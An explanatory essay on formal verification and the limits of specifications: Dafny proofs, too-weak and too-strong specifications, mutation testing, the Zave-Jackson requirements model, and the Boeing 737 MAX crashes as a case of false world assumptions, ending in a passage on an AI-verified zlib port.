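# Complete specifications and the limits of proving that software does no harm

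## What formal verification proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a specification. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, which behaviours of the program are acceptable. A machine usually checks the proof. If the proof passes, the result holds in every case the specification covers, including cases nobody thought to try. Hoare (1969) gave the method much of its present form in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on work by Robert Floyd. Researchers have since verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

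Formal verification guarantees only what the specification states. A proof could therefore show that software does no harm only if someone can first write "no harm" into a specification.

### A small program and its proof

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. It takes an input, and each execution of it on some input is a run. Consider a program that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the guide to a programming language with a built-in verifier, sets this as its opening exercise. One solution looks like this:

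```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures a <= c && b <= c
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a < b { c := b; } else { c := a; }
}
```

The line in braces is the program. The sign `:=` puts a value into a variable, `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". The lines beginning with `ensures` are the specification. Each is a postcondition, a condition that must hold when the run ends. Together they require c to be at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a program that ignored minus signs and added the numbers would pass, returning 8 for the inputs 3 and 5.

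Many programs also need a precondition, a condition that the input must meet before the program runs. The Dafny guide has a program that takes x and y and returns x + y, which should be greater than x, and x − y, which should be less than x. This works only if y is positive, so Dafny rejects the program until its author adds the line `requires 0 < y`. The caller must then make sure that y is positive, and the author can assume that it is. If a caller supplies a negative y anyway, the proof does not cover the results. Max works for any two whole numbers, so it has no precondition.

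The proof for Max uses a rule that Hoare calls the axiom of assignment. A condition holds after the instruction `c := b` if replacing c by b throughout the condition gives a statement that was already true beforehand. If a is less than b, the program runs `c := b`, and the substitution leaves three things to show: a ≤ b, b ≤ b, and that b equals a or b. The first follows from a being less than b, and the other two are true of any numbers. If a is not less than b, then b ≤ a and the program runs `c := a`. We must now show that a ≤ a, that b ≤ a, and that a equals a or b, which are true for the same reasons. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these two cases, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

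What the proof establishes has the same shape for every program of this kind:

*For every input meeting the precondition, the output meets the postcondition.*

In symbols, with P for the precondition, Q for the program and R for the postcondition, this is ∀x (P(x) → R(x, Q(x))). Hoare wrote it as P{Q}R, where R is guaranteed only if the program finishes. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves, with no precondition, that the quotient and remainder are right when the program stops. If y is zero, the program keeps subtracting zero and never stops, but the theorem is still true because it concerns only runs that end. Later tools also prove termination. Dafny does so except for loops that the programmer has specially marked.

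### The proof checker

Hoare's formal proof for the division program, which has only four assignments, takes twelve lines, and he calls it "excessively tedious", so the work is better suited to a machine. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof system Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the core of such a checker can be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely. It then doesn't matter who or what found the proof. Even if an AI system produces nonsense nine times out of ten, the checker will, as Kleppmann observes, reject the nonsense and make the system try again.

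Dafny searches for the proof itself, using an automatic solver. When it rejects a program, the program may be wrong, or the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. Acceptance is more informative, because it means Dafny has found a proof that the program meets its specification. The user must still assume that the checker, the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

### Proof compared with testing

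Most programmers gain confidence in a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) distinguishes testing, which checks a specification against finitely many inputs, from proof, which checks it against all of them. An example in Edsger Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* shows how large this difference can be. A machine at his university multiplied 27-digit binary numbers. It could do about 2¹⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications a second, so trying each one once would take about 2⁴⁰ seconds, or some 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

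Testing can prove a function correct when it has few enough possible inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function with two yes-or-no inputs, for example, needs only four tests. Tests also run the real program on a real machine, so they can expose a faulty compiler or chip that a proof about the program's text would assume works correctly. De Moura, though enthusiastic about proof, calls the two methods complementary.

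For a long time, cost favoured testing over formal verification. As of 2009, according to Kleppmann, the verified operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of program code and had required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. He reckons that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs would have. Cost is a practical limit, though, and AI is quickly reducing it. De Moura describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison in which a general-purpose AI model, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved a central theorem about it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents had written and verified security software, including cryptography and the TLS 1.3 protocol for secure connections, with the verifier determining whether the code was correct. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to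 the specification, where people must make sure that the properties they prove are the ones they care about.

### Verification and validation

Verification establishes whether a product meets its specification, and validation establishes whether the specification described the right product. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". A system can pass verification and then fail validation, and further proof that it meets its specification would not help. The remedies the handbook lists are redesign and negotiation with the customer and other stakeholders, and in some cases the project is cancelled.

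Lahiri gives an example of how this happens in software. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, dropping the 2 altogether, and either result fits the request. A programmer can write a formal specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but if the user meant the other reading, the proof is valid for a program they didn't want. Only the user can settle which reading is right, because their intent, meaning what they want from the software, exists nowhere else. Testing has the same limit, since testers also need to know the right answer before they can tell whether the program gave it.

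A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The Dafny guide starts with a program for the absolute value of a number, which turns −3 into 3, and gives it the postcondition that the result is never negative. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies this postcondition. The omission matters even when the program is correct, because Dafny uses only the postcondition when it checks other code that calls the program, so it cannot confirm that the absolute value of 3 is 3. The guide repairs the specification by adding that the result must equal the input or its negative.

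The theorem about zlib has a precondition, that the data be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, and a postcondition, that compressing and then decompressing the data returns the original. This is a valuable guarantee for a compression library, but two programs that merely copied their input would also satisfy the theorem, since it doesn't require the compressed version to be shorter. Readers assume that requirement because they know what compression is for.

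### From wants to effects

Between what people want from software and what the software does to them lie several steps:

*what people want → specification → program → effects on people*

Proof applies to the middle link, between specification and program, because both are formal texts and proof is a relation between formal texts. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes a similar chain, from properties to specification to implementation to reality, and considers every gap in it a substantial difficulty for formal methods.

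When people turn what they want from software into a specification, only the specification is a formal text. In 1969 Hoare carefully limited his techniques to cases where the user's intentions can be described rigorously. De Moura suggests one way to make the step easier, which is to write a slow program that is obviously correct, treat it as the specification, and prove that a fast program always gives the same answers. This helps, but someone still has to judge that the slow program is obviously correct.

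The effects of a program depend on things outside it. Suppose a hospital system uses Max to choose the higher of two suggested doses of a drug. The proof still guarantees that Max returns the larger number, but whether the patient recovers depends on the drug, the patient and the reason there were two suggestions. Proving anything about these effects requires a world model, a mathematical description of the program's surroundings and of how its outputs change them. The result then holds in the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, states that what such a result means in reality depends on how accurate the model is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the same condition in its short definition of formal verification, a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

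### The dispute about harm

Some researchers want to extend proof far enough to show that powerful AI systems will not cause harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that grew out of this aim. In an earlier description of the programme, ARIA proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The proposal is one of a family of approaches that advocates call Guaranteed Safe AI. Ammann (2026), who directs the programme, starts its revised thesis from a more immediate problem, that AI agents write software far faster than anyone can verify it. She expects the same gap to open in science, engineering and decision making.

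Critics answer that nobody can fully specify harm. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library and likes formal verification, thinks the world-model approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He considers a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the material already in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that filling the gaps in microbiology would take something like a thousand years of progress. He also objects that AI models are far too large for verification tools to handle. Better tools could weaken the objection about size, and better biology could weaken the one about DNA, but neither would determine how much risk to how many people still counts as "safe". De Moura, on the other side of the argument,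 concedes that anyone who specifies a voting system or a medical device is choosing values as well as logic, and asks who decides what "correct" means.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, takes a middle position. It accepts that verification cannot remove every risk and recommends it for what people can define formally: which files a process may read, which systems an AI agent may operate in, and how much data may leave a network. Such guarantees are useful, but it is much less clear whether they add up to a guarantee against harm. That depends on three questions. First, does verification need a complete specification, one that leaves out nothing people intended, or is a partial one useful? Second, if it needs a complete one, can anyone write it for software that affects many people who want different things? Third, if someone could, what would the proof establish about those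 people's welfare, as opposed to the variables that represent it?

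## When a specification is complete

A specification is complete if every program that meets it would be acceptable to the people who asked for the software. To make this exact, we can treat a program's behaviour as the set of all pairs of an input and the output the program returns for it. For example, the set for max includes the input (3, 5) paired with the output 5. A specification also determines a set, made up of the pairs it accepts. So does intent, at least in principle, since we could ask the people who want the software whether they would accept any given pair. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call these sets relations in *Verus-SpecGym*. A specification is faithful if the specified relation equals the intended one.

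### Too weak and too strong

Agarwal and colleagues use a program that searches a sorted list for a number to illustrate how a specification can miss this target. The program should return the position of the number's first occurrence, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer for 20 is 1.

If the postcondition requires only that the returned position hold a 20, it accepts 3, an unwanted answer. The specified relation contains a pair that the intended relation lacks, so the specification is too weak, and a verifier could approve a wrong program. If the postcondition instead always requires a position that holds the number, it rejects −1, the right answer for 24, which is not in the list. The intended relation then contains a pair that the specified relation lacks, so the specification is too strong, and correct programs fail verification.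 People tend to discover that a specification is too strong because the proof fails, but they can miss that one is too weak because the proof succeeds.

Mistakes in a precondition have the opposite effect. A precondition that demands too much makes the specification too weak. If it requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before, the list with three 20s falls outside it, and the program may return anything for that list. The specification becomes too strong if the precondition checks only the length of the list, because the program must then handle the unsorted list 3, 2, 3, which the user had promised never to supply. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with one rule: a specification rejects an input-output pair only when the input meets the precondition and the output fails the postcondition. We can treat intent in the same way, so that any output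 is acceptable for an input that nobody will supply.

With ⊆ meaning that every pair in the first set is also in the second, the argument for trusting a verified program has two premises and a conclusion:

- program ⊆ specification
- specification ⊆ intent
- therefore, program ⊆ intent

Formal verification establishes the first line, that the program meets its specification. The second line, that the specification accepts nothing unacceptable, is completeness. A complete specification doesn't have to be faithful, because it can be too strong, rejecting some acceptable programs, and still accept no unacceptable ones.

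Research papers define "complete" and "sound" differently. Huang and colleagues call a specification "complete" when it accepts only the right pairs and "sound" when it accepts all of them. Agarwal and colleagues reverse the two terms. Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use the terms as Huang and colleagues do, but they compare the specification with the intended outputs, whereas Huang and colleagues compare it with an existing program. Describing a specification as "too weak" or "too strong" avoids the ambiguity.

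### Completeness relative to a program and to intent

Whether a specification is compared with a program or with intent matters more than the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues train AI models to write specifications for existing programs. One of their examples is a version of Max for whole lists. If the specification doesn't require the result to be one of the numbers in the list, it accepts 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The program never returns 100 for that list, so the specification is too weak relative to the program.

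This kind of completeness can be proved, because it relates two formal texts. If the program always gives the same output for the same input and meets the specification, it is enough to prove that the specification accepts only one output for each input. Huang and colleagues estimate completeness with less effort. They run the program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and count how many of the wrong input-output pairs the specification rejects. In their worked example, the specification above rejects one of four wrong pairs, and a version that also requires the result to be in the list rejects three. But a specification that is complete relative to a program also describes the program's mistakes. If a programmer accidentally wrote code that returned the smallest number, the complete specification of that code would require the smallest number. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their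 measure cannot recover an intent that is absent from the code.

Completeness can also be judged relative to the user's informal intent, but Lahiri (2024) observes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches that intent. This is a limit in principle, because a formal statement of the intent would be another specification. Someone could prove that the two specifications agree, but the same doubt would apply to the new one.

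The CLEVER benchmark contains 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a human wrote in Lean. An AI system's specification counts as correct only if it is proved equivalent to the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the benchmark with the help of three AI systems and found 80 of the 161 references arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases the error was a slip in writing Lean, such as "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Most of the other errors came from misreading the English. Another 13 problems had sound references, but their descriptions could reasonably be read in other ways.

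Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the others, the AI systems wrote a program and proved that it met the specification.

### Sorting a list

Sorting shows how people come to leave something out. "The output is in increasing order" looks like a definition of sorting, and Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, note that many newcomers to verification stop there. But a program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, since an empty list has no two numbers out of order. So does a program that returns 1, 42, 100 when given 1, 6, 7, 2. Nothing connects the output to the input. The repaired version has a second clause:

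```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |output| - 1 ==> output[i] <= output[i+1]
  ensures multiset(input) == multiset(output)
```

The first `ensures` line means that no item is larger than the next one. The second means that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, because a multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats. A clause that required only the same length would be too weak, since the program could return a list of zeros. So would one that required the same items without counting them, since the program could drop duplicates. A clause requiring the output to equal the input would be too strong, since only lists that were already sorted could meet it.

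For whole numbers, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each input, because the smallest number must come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. The specification is therefore complete as a relation between lists of numbers.

People rarely sort bare numbers, though. Suppose a hospital sorts patient records by age and two patients are 40. Either order satisfies the specification. If the records were in alphabetical order before, and staff expect patients of the same age to stay that way, the specification is too weak and needs a clause that keeps tied records in their original order. If nobody cares about the order of ties, that clause makes the specification too strong. Feng and colleagues found that two of their own AI-written specifications were too strong in this way, imposing constraints that the problem had not mentioned, such as a rule for breaking ties.

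The two clauses also don't limit running time. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* counts it as a virtue that they allow any sorting method, even bogosort, which shuffles the list until it happens to be in order. This leaves programmers free to choose a method, but a program that tries every possible order one by one could also pass. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second. The clauses don't limit memory either, so a verified program might need more than the machine has.

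Pairs of inputs and outputs cannot express these requirements unless they also record the number of steps and the memory used. Completeness therefore depends on what the pairs record. A specification that is complete for the returned list can be incomplete when running time matters, and one that also covers running time can be incomplete when battery use matters.

### Frame conditions

Many programs change stored data, and their specifications need clauses, called frame conditions, about what stays the same. For example, a program might move £10 from Ann's bank account to Bob's. The obvious postcondition is that Ann's balance ends £10 lower and Bob's £10 higher, but a program that also empties Carol's account meets it. A frame condition rules this out by requiring every other balance to be the same after the run as before.

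Such clauses are easy to forget because people describe a task by what it changes. Nobody who asks for a transfer adds that Carol should keep her money. The list of things to leave alone is also much longer than the list of changes, and it grows whenever someone adds data to the system.

Dafny deals with this by reversing the default. A method may change only the existing objects that its author names in a `modifies` line, so if each account is a separate object, the verifier rejects a transfer that changes Carol's account without naming it. If all the balances are in one array, permission to modify the array covers every balance, and the author must write the frame condition by hand. The default works because a programming language has a complete list of the memory a program can reach, but no such list exists for the people and things that software can affect outside the computer.

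Specifications can also omit part of what a program returns. Goldweber and colleagues found several verified systems whose postconditions covered only some of the many fields in an output. One was Amazon's verified encryption library, whose specification would have accepted an encryption program that returned a single zero byte for every message. The actual program appeared to be correct, but the proof did not guarantee that it was.

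### Leftpad and the length of a word

Leftpad is a tiny program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Padding "foo" to a width of 5 with exclamation marks gives "!!foo". Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, invited people to prove versions of it correct and had gathered 22 proofs when he looked back on the project in *Let's Prove Leftpad*. The specification has three clauses:

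1. The output's length is the requested width or the length of the original text, whichever is larger.
2. The output begins with padding characters and nothing else.
3. The output ends with the original text.

These look complete, yet several of the verified programs disagree on ordinary text because their languages define "length" differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, often builds one visible character from several numbered parts. An é can be a single part or an e followed by an accent, and a Hebrew letter with vowel and chanting marks can have four parts. To pad that Hebrew letter to a width of ten, a program should add nine hyphens, but the Lean version adds six because it counts each part as a character. Java counts a treble clef as two units, while Lean counts it as one. Each proof is valid for its own language's definition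 of length, so a program can be proved correct and handle unaccented English properly but still misalign pointed Hebrew.

Wayne replied to this criticism in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025). He explains that the proofs covered only a rough proxy for visual alignment. One reason is the effort required, since the core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long. Another is that people may not know how to express the property they want. Whether a reader perceives two lines as aligned depends on the font, and in many fonts five capital Ms are wider than five vertical bars. Counting visible characters would fix the Hebrew example, but Chinese characters and many emoji are double width even in fonts that give every Latin letter the same space. A complete specification of alignment would need facts about screens and eyes, which lie outside the program.

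### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches intent, but people can check it for signs of trouble. The simplest sign is vacuity, which means that the specification rules nothing out. Proofs and Intuitions describes two ways this happens. Every program passes if no input can meet the precondition, because there is no case to check, or if every output meets the postcondition. The first fault can be hard to spot in a long specification, with x > 10 on one line and x < 5 on another. To find it, a user asks the verifier to prove something false, such as 1 = 2, from the precondition alone. If the verifier succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself. Goldweber and colleagues cite the company Notional Finance, which discovered in January 2022 that its verified financial software allowed the same money to be spent twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual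 inspection had missed it.

Goldweber and colleagues built a set of further checks for Dafny. In one, which needs no proof, a tool checks whether the postconditions mention the input and every part of the output. The first sorting specification fails this check because its only postcondition never mentions the input.

Another check uses concrete examples. A tester picks an output that should be wrong, such as [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], and asks the verifier to prove that the specification rejects it. With the first sorting specification, this proof fails. The tester then asks the verifier to prove that the specification accepts the wrong output. That proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification is faulty.

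Mutation is more automatic. In IronSpec, it starts from a program that already has a proof and makes small changes to the specification:

1. The tool alters one symbol, for example turning ≤ into <.
2. It discards the altered specification if it is weaker than the original or equivalent to it, since the old proof would pass anyway.
3. It discards the altered specification if it is vacuous.
4. It runs the full proof again with what remains.

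If the proof still passes, the program satisfies a requirement that the original specification did not contain. A person must then decide whether anyone intended that requirement. Of 61 surviving mutations, Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms. One true alarm concerned a verified file server. Its specification for writing to a file would have accepted a program that always returned an error.

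*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) alters the program and leaves the specification unchanged. One example program should return the elements common to two lists, but its specification requires only that every element of the result be in both lists. When the tool deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list, and the proof still passes. The repair is to require that an element be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

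Coverage measures turn such experiments into a score. A part of the program is covered if altering it makes the proof fail. Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 altered programs from 794 originals, and on average the specifications caught 82% of the alterations. The uncaught alterations are hard to interpret. The team spent eight hours examining 284 of them and traced 77 to five weak specifications. Another 157 were harmless because the altered program behaved exactly like the original, and the remaining 50 were unclear. A perfect score would mean that every part of the program matters to the specification, but it would not reveal a requirement that both the programmer and the specification writer forgot, because the program would contain no corresponding code to alter.

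Feng and colleagues generate random outputs and look for a wrong one that the specification accepts. This works only when each input has a single right answer, so it would wrongly flag a sorting specification that allows tied items in any order. The method takes little effort, and it found 18 problems in CLEVER, 16 of them specifications that were too weak. A later audit by Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty specifications in the same benchmark, so fixing only what the random tests found would have left dozens of faulty specifications.

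### Sufficient completeness

John Guttag and James Horning defined a kind of completeness in the 1970s that concerns only the formal text. It applies to algebraic specifications, which describe a data type through equations between its operations. A stack, for example, is a pile of items in which the last one added is the first to come off. Write `empty` for the empty stack, `push(s, x)` for stack s with x added on top, `pop` for removing the top item and `top` for reading it:

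- `pop(push(s, x)) = s`
- `top(push(s, x)) = x`
- `isEmpty(empty) = true`
- `isEmpty(push(s, x)) = false`

The specification is sufficiently complete if its equations determine the result of every expression that should return an ordinary value, such as a number or true or false. Suppose we push 3, push 5, pop once and read the top. The first equation reduces the stack to `push(empty, 3)`, and the second gives the answer 3. But no equation applies to `top(empty)`, so the four equations are not sufficiently complete. Whoever writes the specification must add one, perhaps making the result an error, and must also decide what `pop(empty)` means.

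No algorithm can decide sufficient completeness for every set of equations, but authors can guarantee it by following a pattern with one equation for each way of building the data. Testing for sufficient completeness can reveal questions without answers, but not whether the answers are the ones people wanted. For example, a queue, in which the first item added is the first to leave, has the same operations as a stack but different equations. Both specifications can be sufficiently complete, and only the user knows which one they wanted.

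### Software whose intent has gaps

For much real software, people can't accept or reject every pair they are shown, although the definition of completeness assumed they could. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about it. Most of verification's successes are compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels, because these have clear boundaries and agreed purposes. A web browser has no precise specification, and the essay suggests that nobody could write a coherent one.

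PDF, the document format, proved hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. After several years of work, Galois had a formal specification that neither matched existing readers nor expressed an agreed view of what readers should do. More funding would have made the specification more detailed, but it would not have produced that agreement.

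### The case for partial specifications

Proofs about a browser can still be useful. For example, programs written in the safe part of the programming language Rust are guaranteed to have no memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the data it should be using. Attackers exploit these errors to take over machines. The Rust compiler checks for them without any information about what the program is for, and the guarantee holds as long as any code marked "unsafe" is also free of them. Galois gives this as an example of a simple specification that covers only one aspect of a program.

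Verification does not need a complete specification. A proof that a program meets a partial specification is as valid as any other, and it stays valid when someone adds requirements later. Each new requirement that the program provably meets rules out some of the pairs that were still possible. Partial specifications are also easier to compare with intent, because people can agree that they want no memory errors without agreeing on everything a browser should do. Lahiri therefore describes a range of specifications for different reliability needs.

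A specification needs to be complete only when it is used to prove that nothing unacceptable can happen. A program without memory errors, for example, can still delete a patient's records. Proving more properties helps, but it is enough only if everything the combined specification still allows is acceptable. Deciding that requires a judgement about what the program is intended to do.

One shortcut is to make the specification stronger than necessary. A program that cannot write to the disk cannot destroy the files on it, and this can be proved without considering what the program is for. This works well for some software, but not when people also need the software to do something. A file server that always returned an error would never damage a file, but it would be useless. If failing to act can also be unacceptable, the specification has to describe the wanted behaviour as well as forbid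 the unwanted.

### Whether a complete specification is a second program

Programmers commonly object that a specification that settles everything a program must do has to be as detailed as the program, so writing it amounts to programming twice. The blog Haskell for all makes this argument against people who hope to give AI systems a specification document and receive finished code. It says they are wrong to think such documents are simpler than the code they describe.

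A complete specification need not be a second program, because describing a result can be much simpler than describing how to reach it. Sorting is the best example. Its specification has two clauses, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. These clauses are shorter than most sorting programs and do not depend on any of them. Proofs and Intuitions contrasts them with a specification that requires "the list produced by merge sort", a particular sorting method. That specification would be a second program, with all the incidental details of the first.

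A specification isn't always simpler than its program. *Let's Prove Leftpad* presents leftpad as a simple program with a complex specification. The Lean program is one line long, but its specification needs three clauses. Short specifications can also make verification look better than it is. In the verified file server, the specification for writing to a file took 7 lines, compared with 54 for the program and proof. But that specification allowed the server to return nothing but errors, so it was short partly because it was incomplete.

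Even a specification as long as the program has some value, because an error survives the proof only if it is in both. Writing the specification also helps people notice cases they had overlooked, and Galois calls it a cliché of the field that this step uncovers most of the bugs. The benefit shrinks when the program and the specification share an assumption. The leftpad programs and their specifications used the same mistaken idea of length, so the proofs could not reveal the error.

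The objection is strongest for software like browsers and PDF readers, whose desired behaviour consists largely of thousands of separate decisions that don't follow from any short principle. A complete specification would have to include each of them. Writing it would take about as much work as writing the program, and someone would first have to make the decisions that nobody has made yet.

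## What a proof takes for granted

Even a complete specification of a program describes only the program. Most of what people want from software is an effect in the world, such as a patient getting help in time or a plane staying in the air. Proving that a verified program will have such an effect requires assumptions about the world. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the proof tool work correctly.

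### Facts about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two computer scientists, worked out in the 1990s how these facts fit together. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as what a requirement is. They concluded that requirements are entirely about the environment, the part of the world that the software is built to affect. Their scheme has three parts:

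- **W**, the domain knowledge: what is true of the environment whether or not anyone builds the software.
- **S**, the specification: what the software must do at the points where it touches the environment.
- **R**, the requirement: what the customer wants to be true of the environment once the software is running.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from their 1997 paper, explains the difference through grammar. W is in the indicative mood, which states facts, while S and R are in the optative mood, which expresses wishes. S differs from R because programmers can implement it directly. The three parts must satisfy

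*W, S ⊢ R*

which means that R can be proved from W and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

Zave and Jackson give an example in a later paper with Carl and Elsa Gunter, *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). A hospital's requirement, R, is that a nurse knows when a patient's heart stops. The software can't detect a stopped heart or inform a nurse directly, but it can read a sound sensor on the patient's chest and switch on a buzzer. S therefore requires the software to sound the buzzer when the sensor has picked up no heartbeat for a set time. W has to include the assumptions that a stopped heart makes the sound fall below the sensor's threshold and that a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer. R follows from W and S together. If the nurse goes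 to another floor, the software still meets S and the proof is still valid, but the nurse won't know that the patient's heart has stopped.

The same paper adds the program, P, and the platform it runs on, M, in a second formula, *M, P ⊢ S*. Formal verification proves this formula, but the proof also rests on an assumption, M, which includes the compiler and the hardware. Together, the two formulas give *W, M, P ⊢ R*. A promise that software will not hurt anyone is a claim about R, so it needs both W and M to be true.

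A proof cannot show that W is true of the real world or that a specification matches intent. People have to check W by measuring sensors and watching nurses. W also has to be consistent with S. If they contradict each other, R follows automatically, for the same reason that a program passes a specification whose precondition no input can meet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs and carried a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

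The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how it worked. MCAS was active only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It read one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the air. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, or up to 2.5 degrees in all. When pilots used the switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again if the reading was still high.

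In Zave and Jackson's terms:

- **R:** the nose comes down automatically only when the plane's true angle is too steep, and the pilots can always keep control.
- **S:** when the sensor reading is too high, in manual flight with flaps up, tilt the stabiliser.
- **W:** the sensor reading is close to the true angle. If it isn't, the pilots will notice the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds.

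On the Lion Air plane, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted it the day before the crash, and nobody had caught the error. On the Ethiopian plane, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right sensor showed about 15. Each time, MCAS followed S and pushed down the nose of a plane that was flying at a normal angle. The investigators did not trace the crashes to MCAS code that departed from its design, so a proof that the code met S would not have prevented them.

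Boeing relied on pilots to respond correctly if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On a real plane, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these alerts, which the tests had left out. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and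 had called the result catastrophic.

The Lion Air plane had flown with the same faulty sensor the evening before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The next morning's crew brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control. The program and its specification were the same on both flights, but the assumption about pilots was true only on the first.

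One piece of software on the MAX did depart from its requirements. Boeing had specified an alert to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but on the delivered planes the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Indonesian investigators listed this among the factors that contributed to the crash. Verification could have caught this mismatch between the program and its specification.

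Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how often and how far MCAS can act. The new S handles some sensor faults that the old W ruled out. The designers still have to assume that the two sensors won't both be wrong in the same way at the same time, but that is much more likely to be true than the old assumption that one particular sensor is right.

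### Attacking a verified compression library

Lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, came out of Kim Morrison's experiment with AI-written proofs. A deliberate attack on it in 2026 tested the other assumption. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (M. CC, 2026) counts about 660 sessions with the coding tool Claude Code and 653 accepted changes to the project between 19 February and 22 April 2026. Accounts differ on who did the work. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) credits ten AI agents working autonomously. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, credits "a general-purpose AI" and mentions ten agents only in connection with a different project, a small verified programming language, Radix.

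The main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at first covered only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* explains that this limit came from the way the AI wrote the program and its proof, not from compression itself. The AI had given the program a fixed amount of "fuel", which limits how many steps it can take, and chose a data limit small enough that it could finish the proof. By June, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the theorem instead covered all data up to a maximum output size chosen by the caller.

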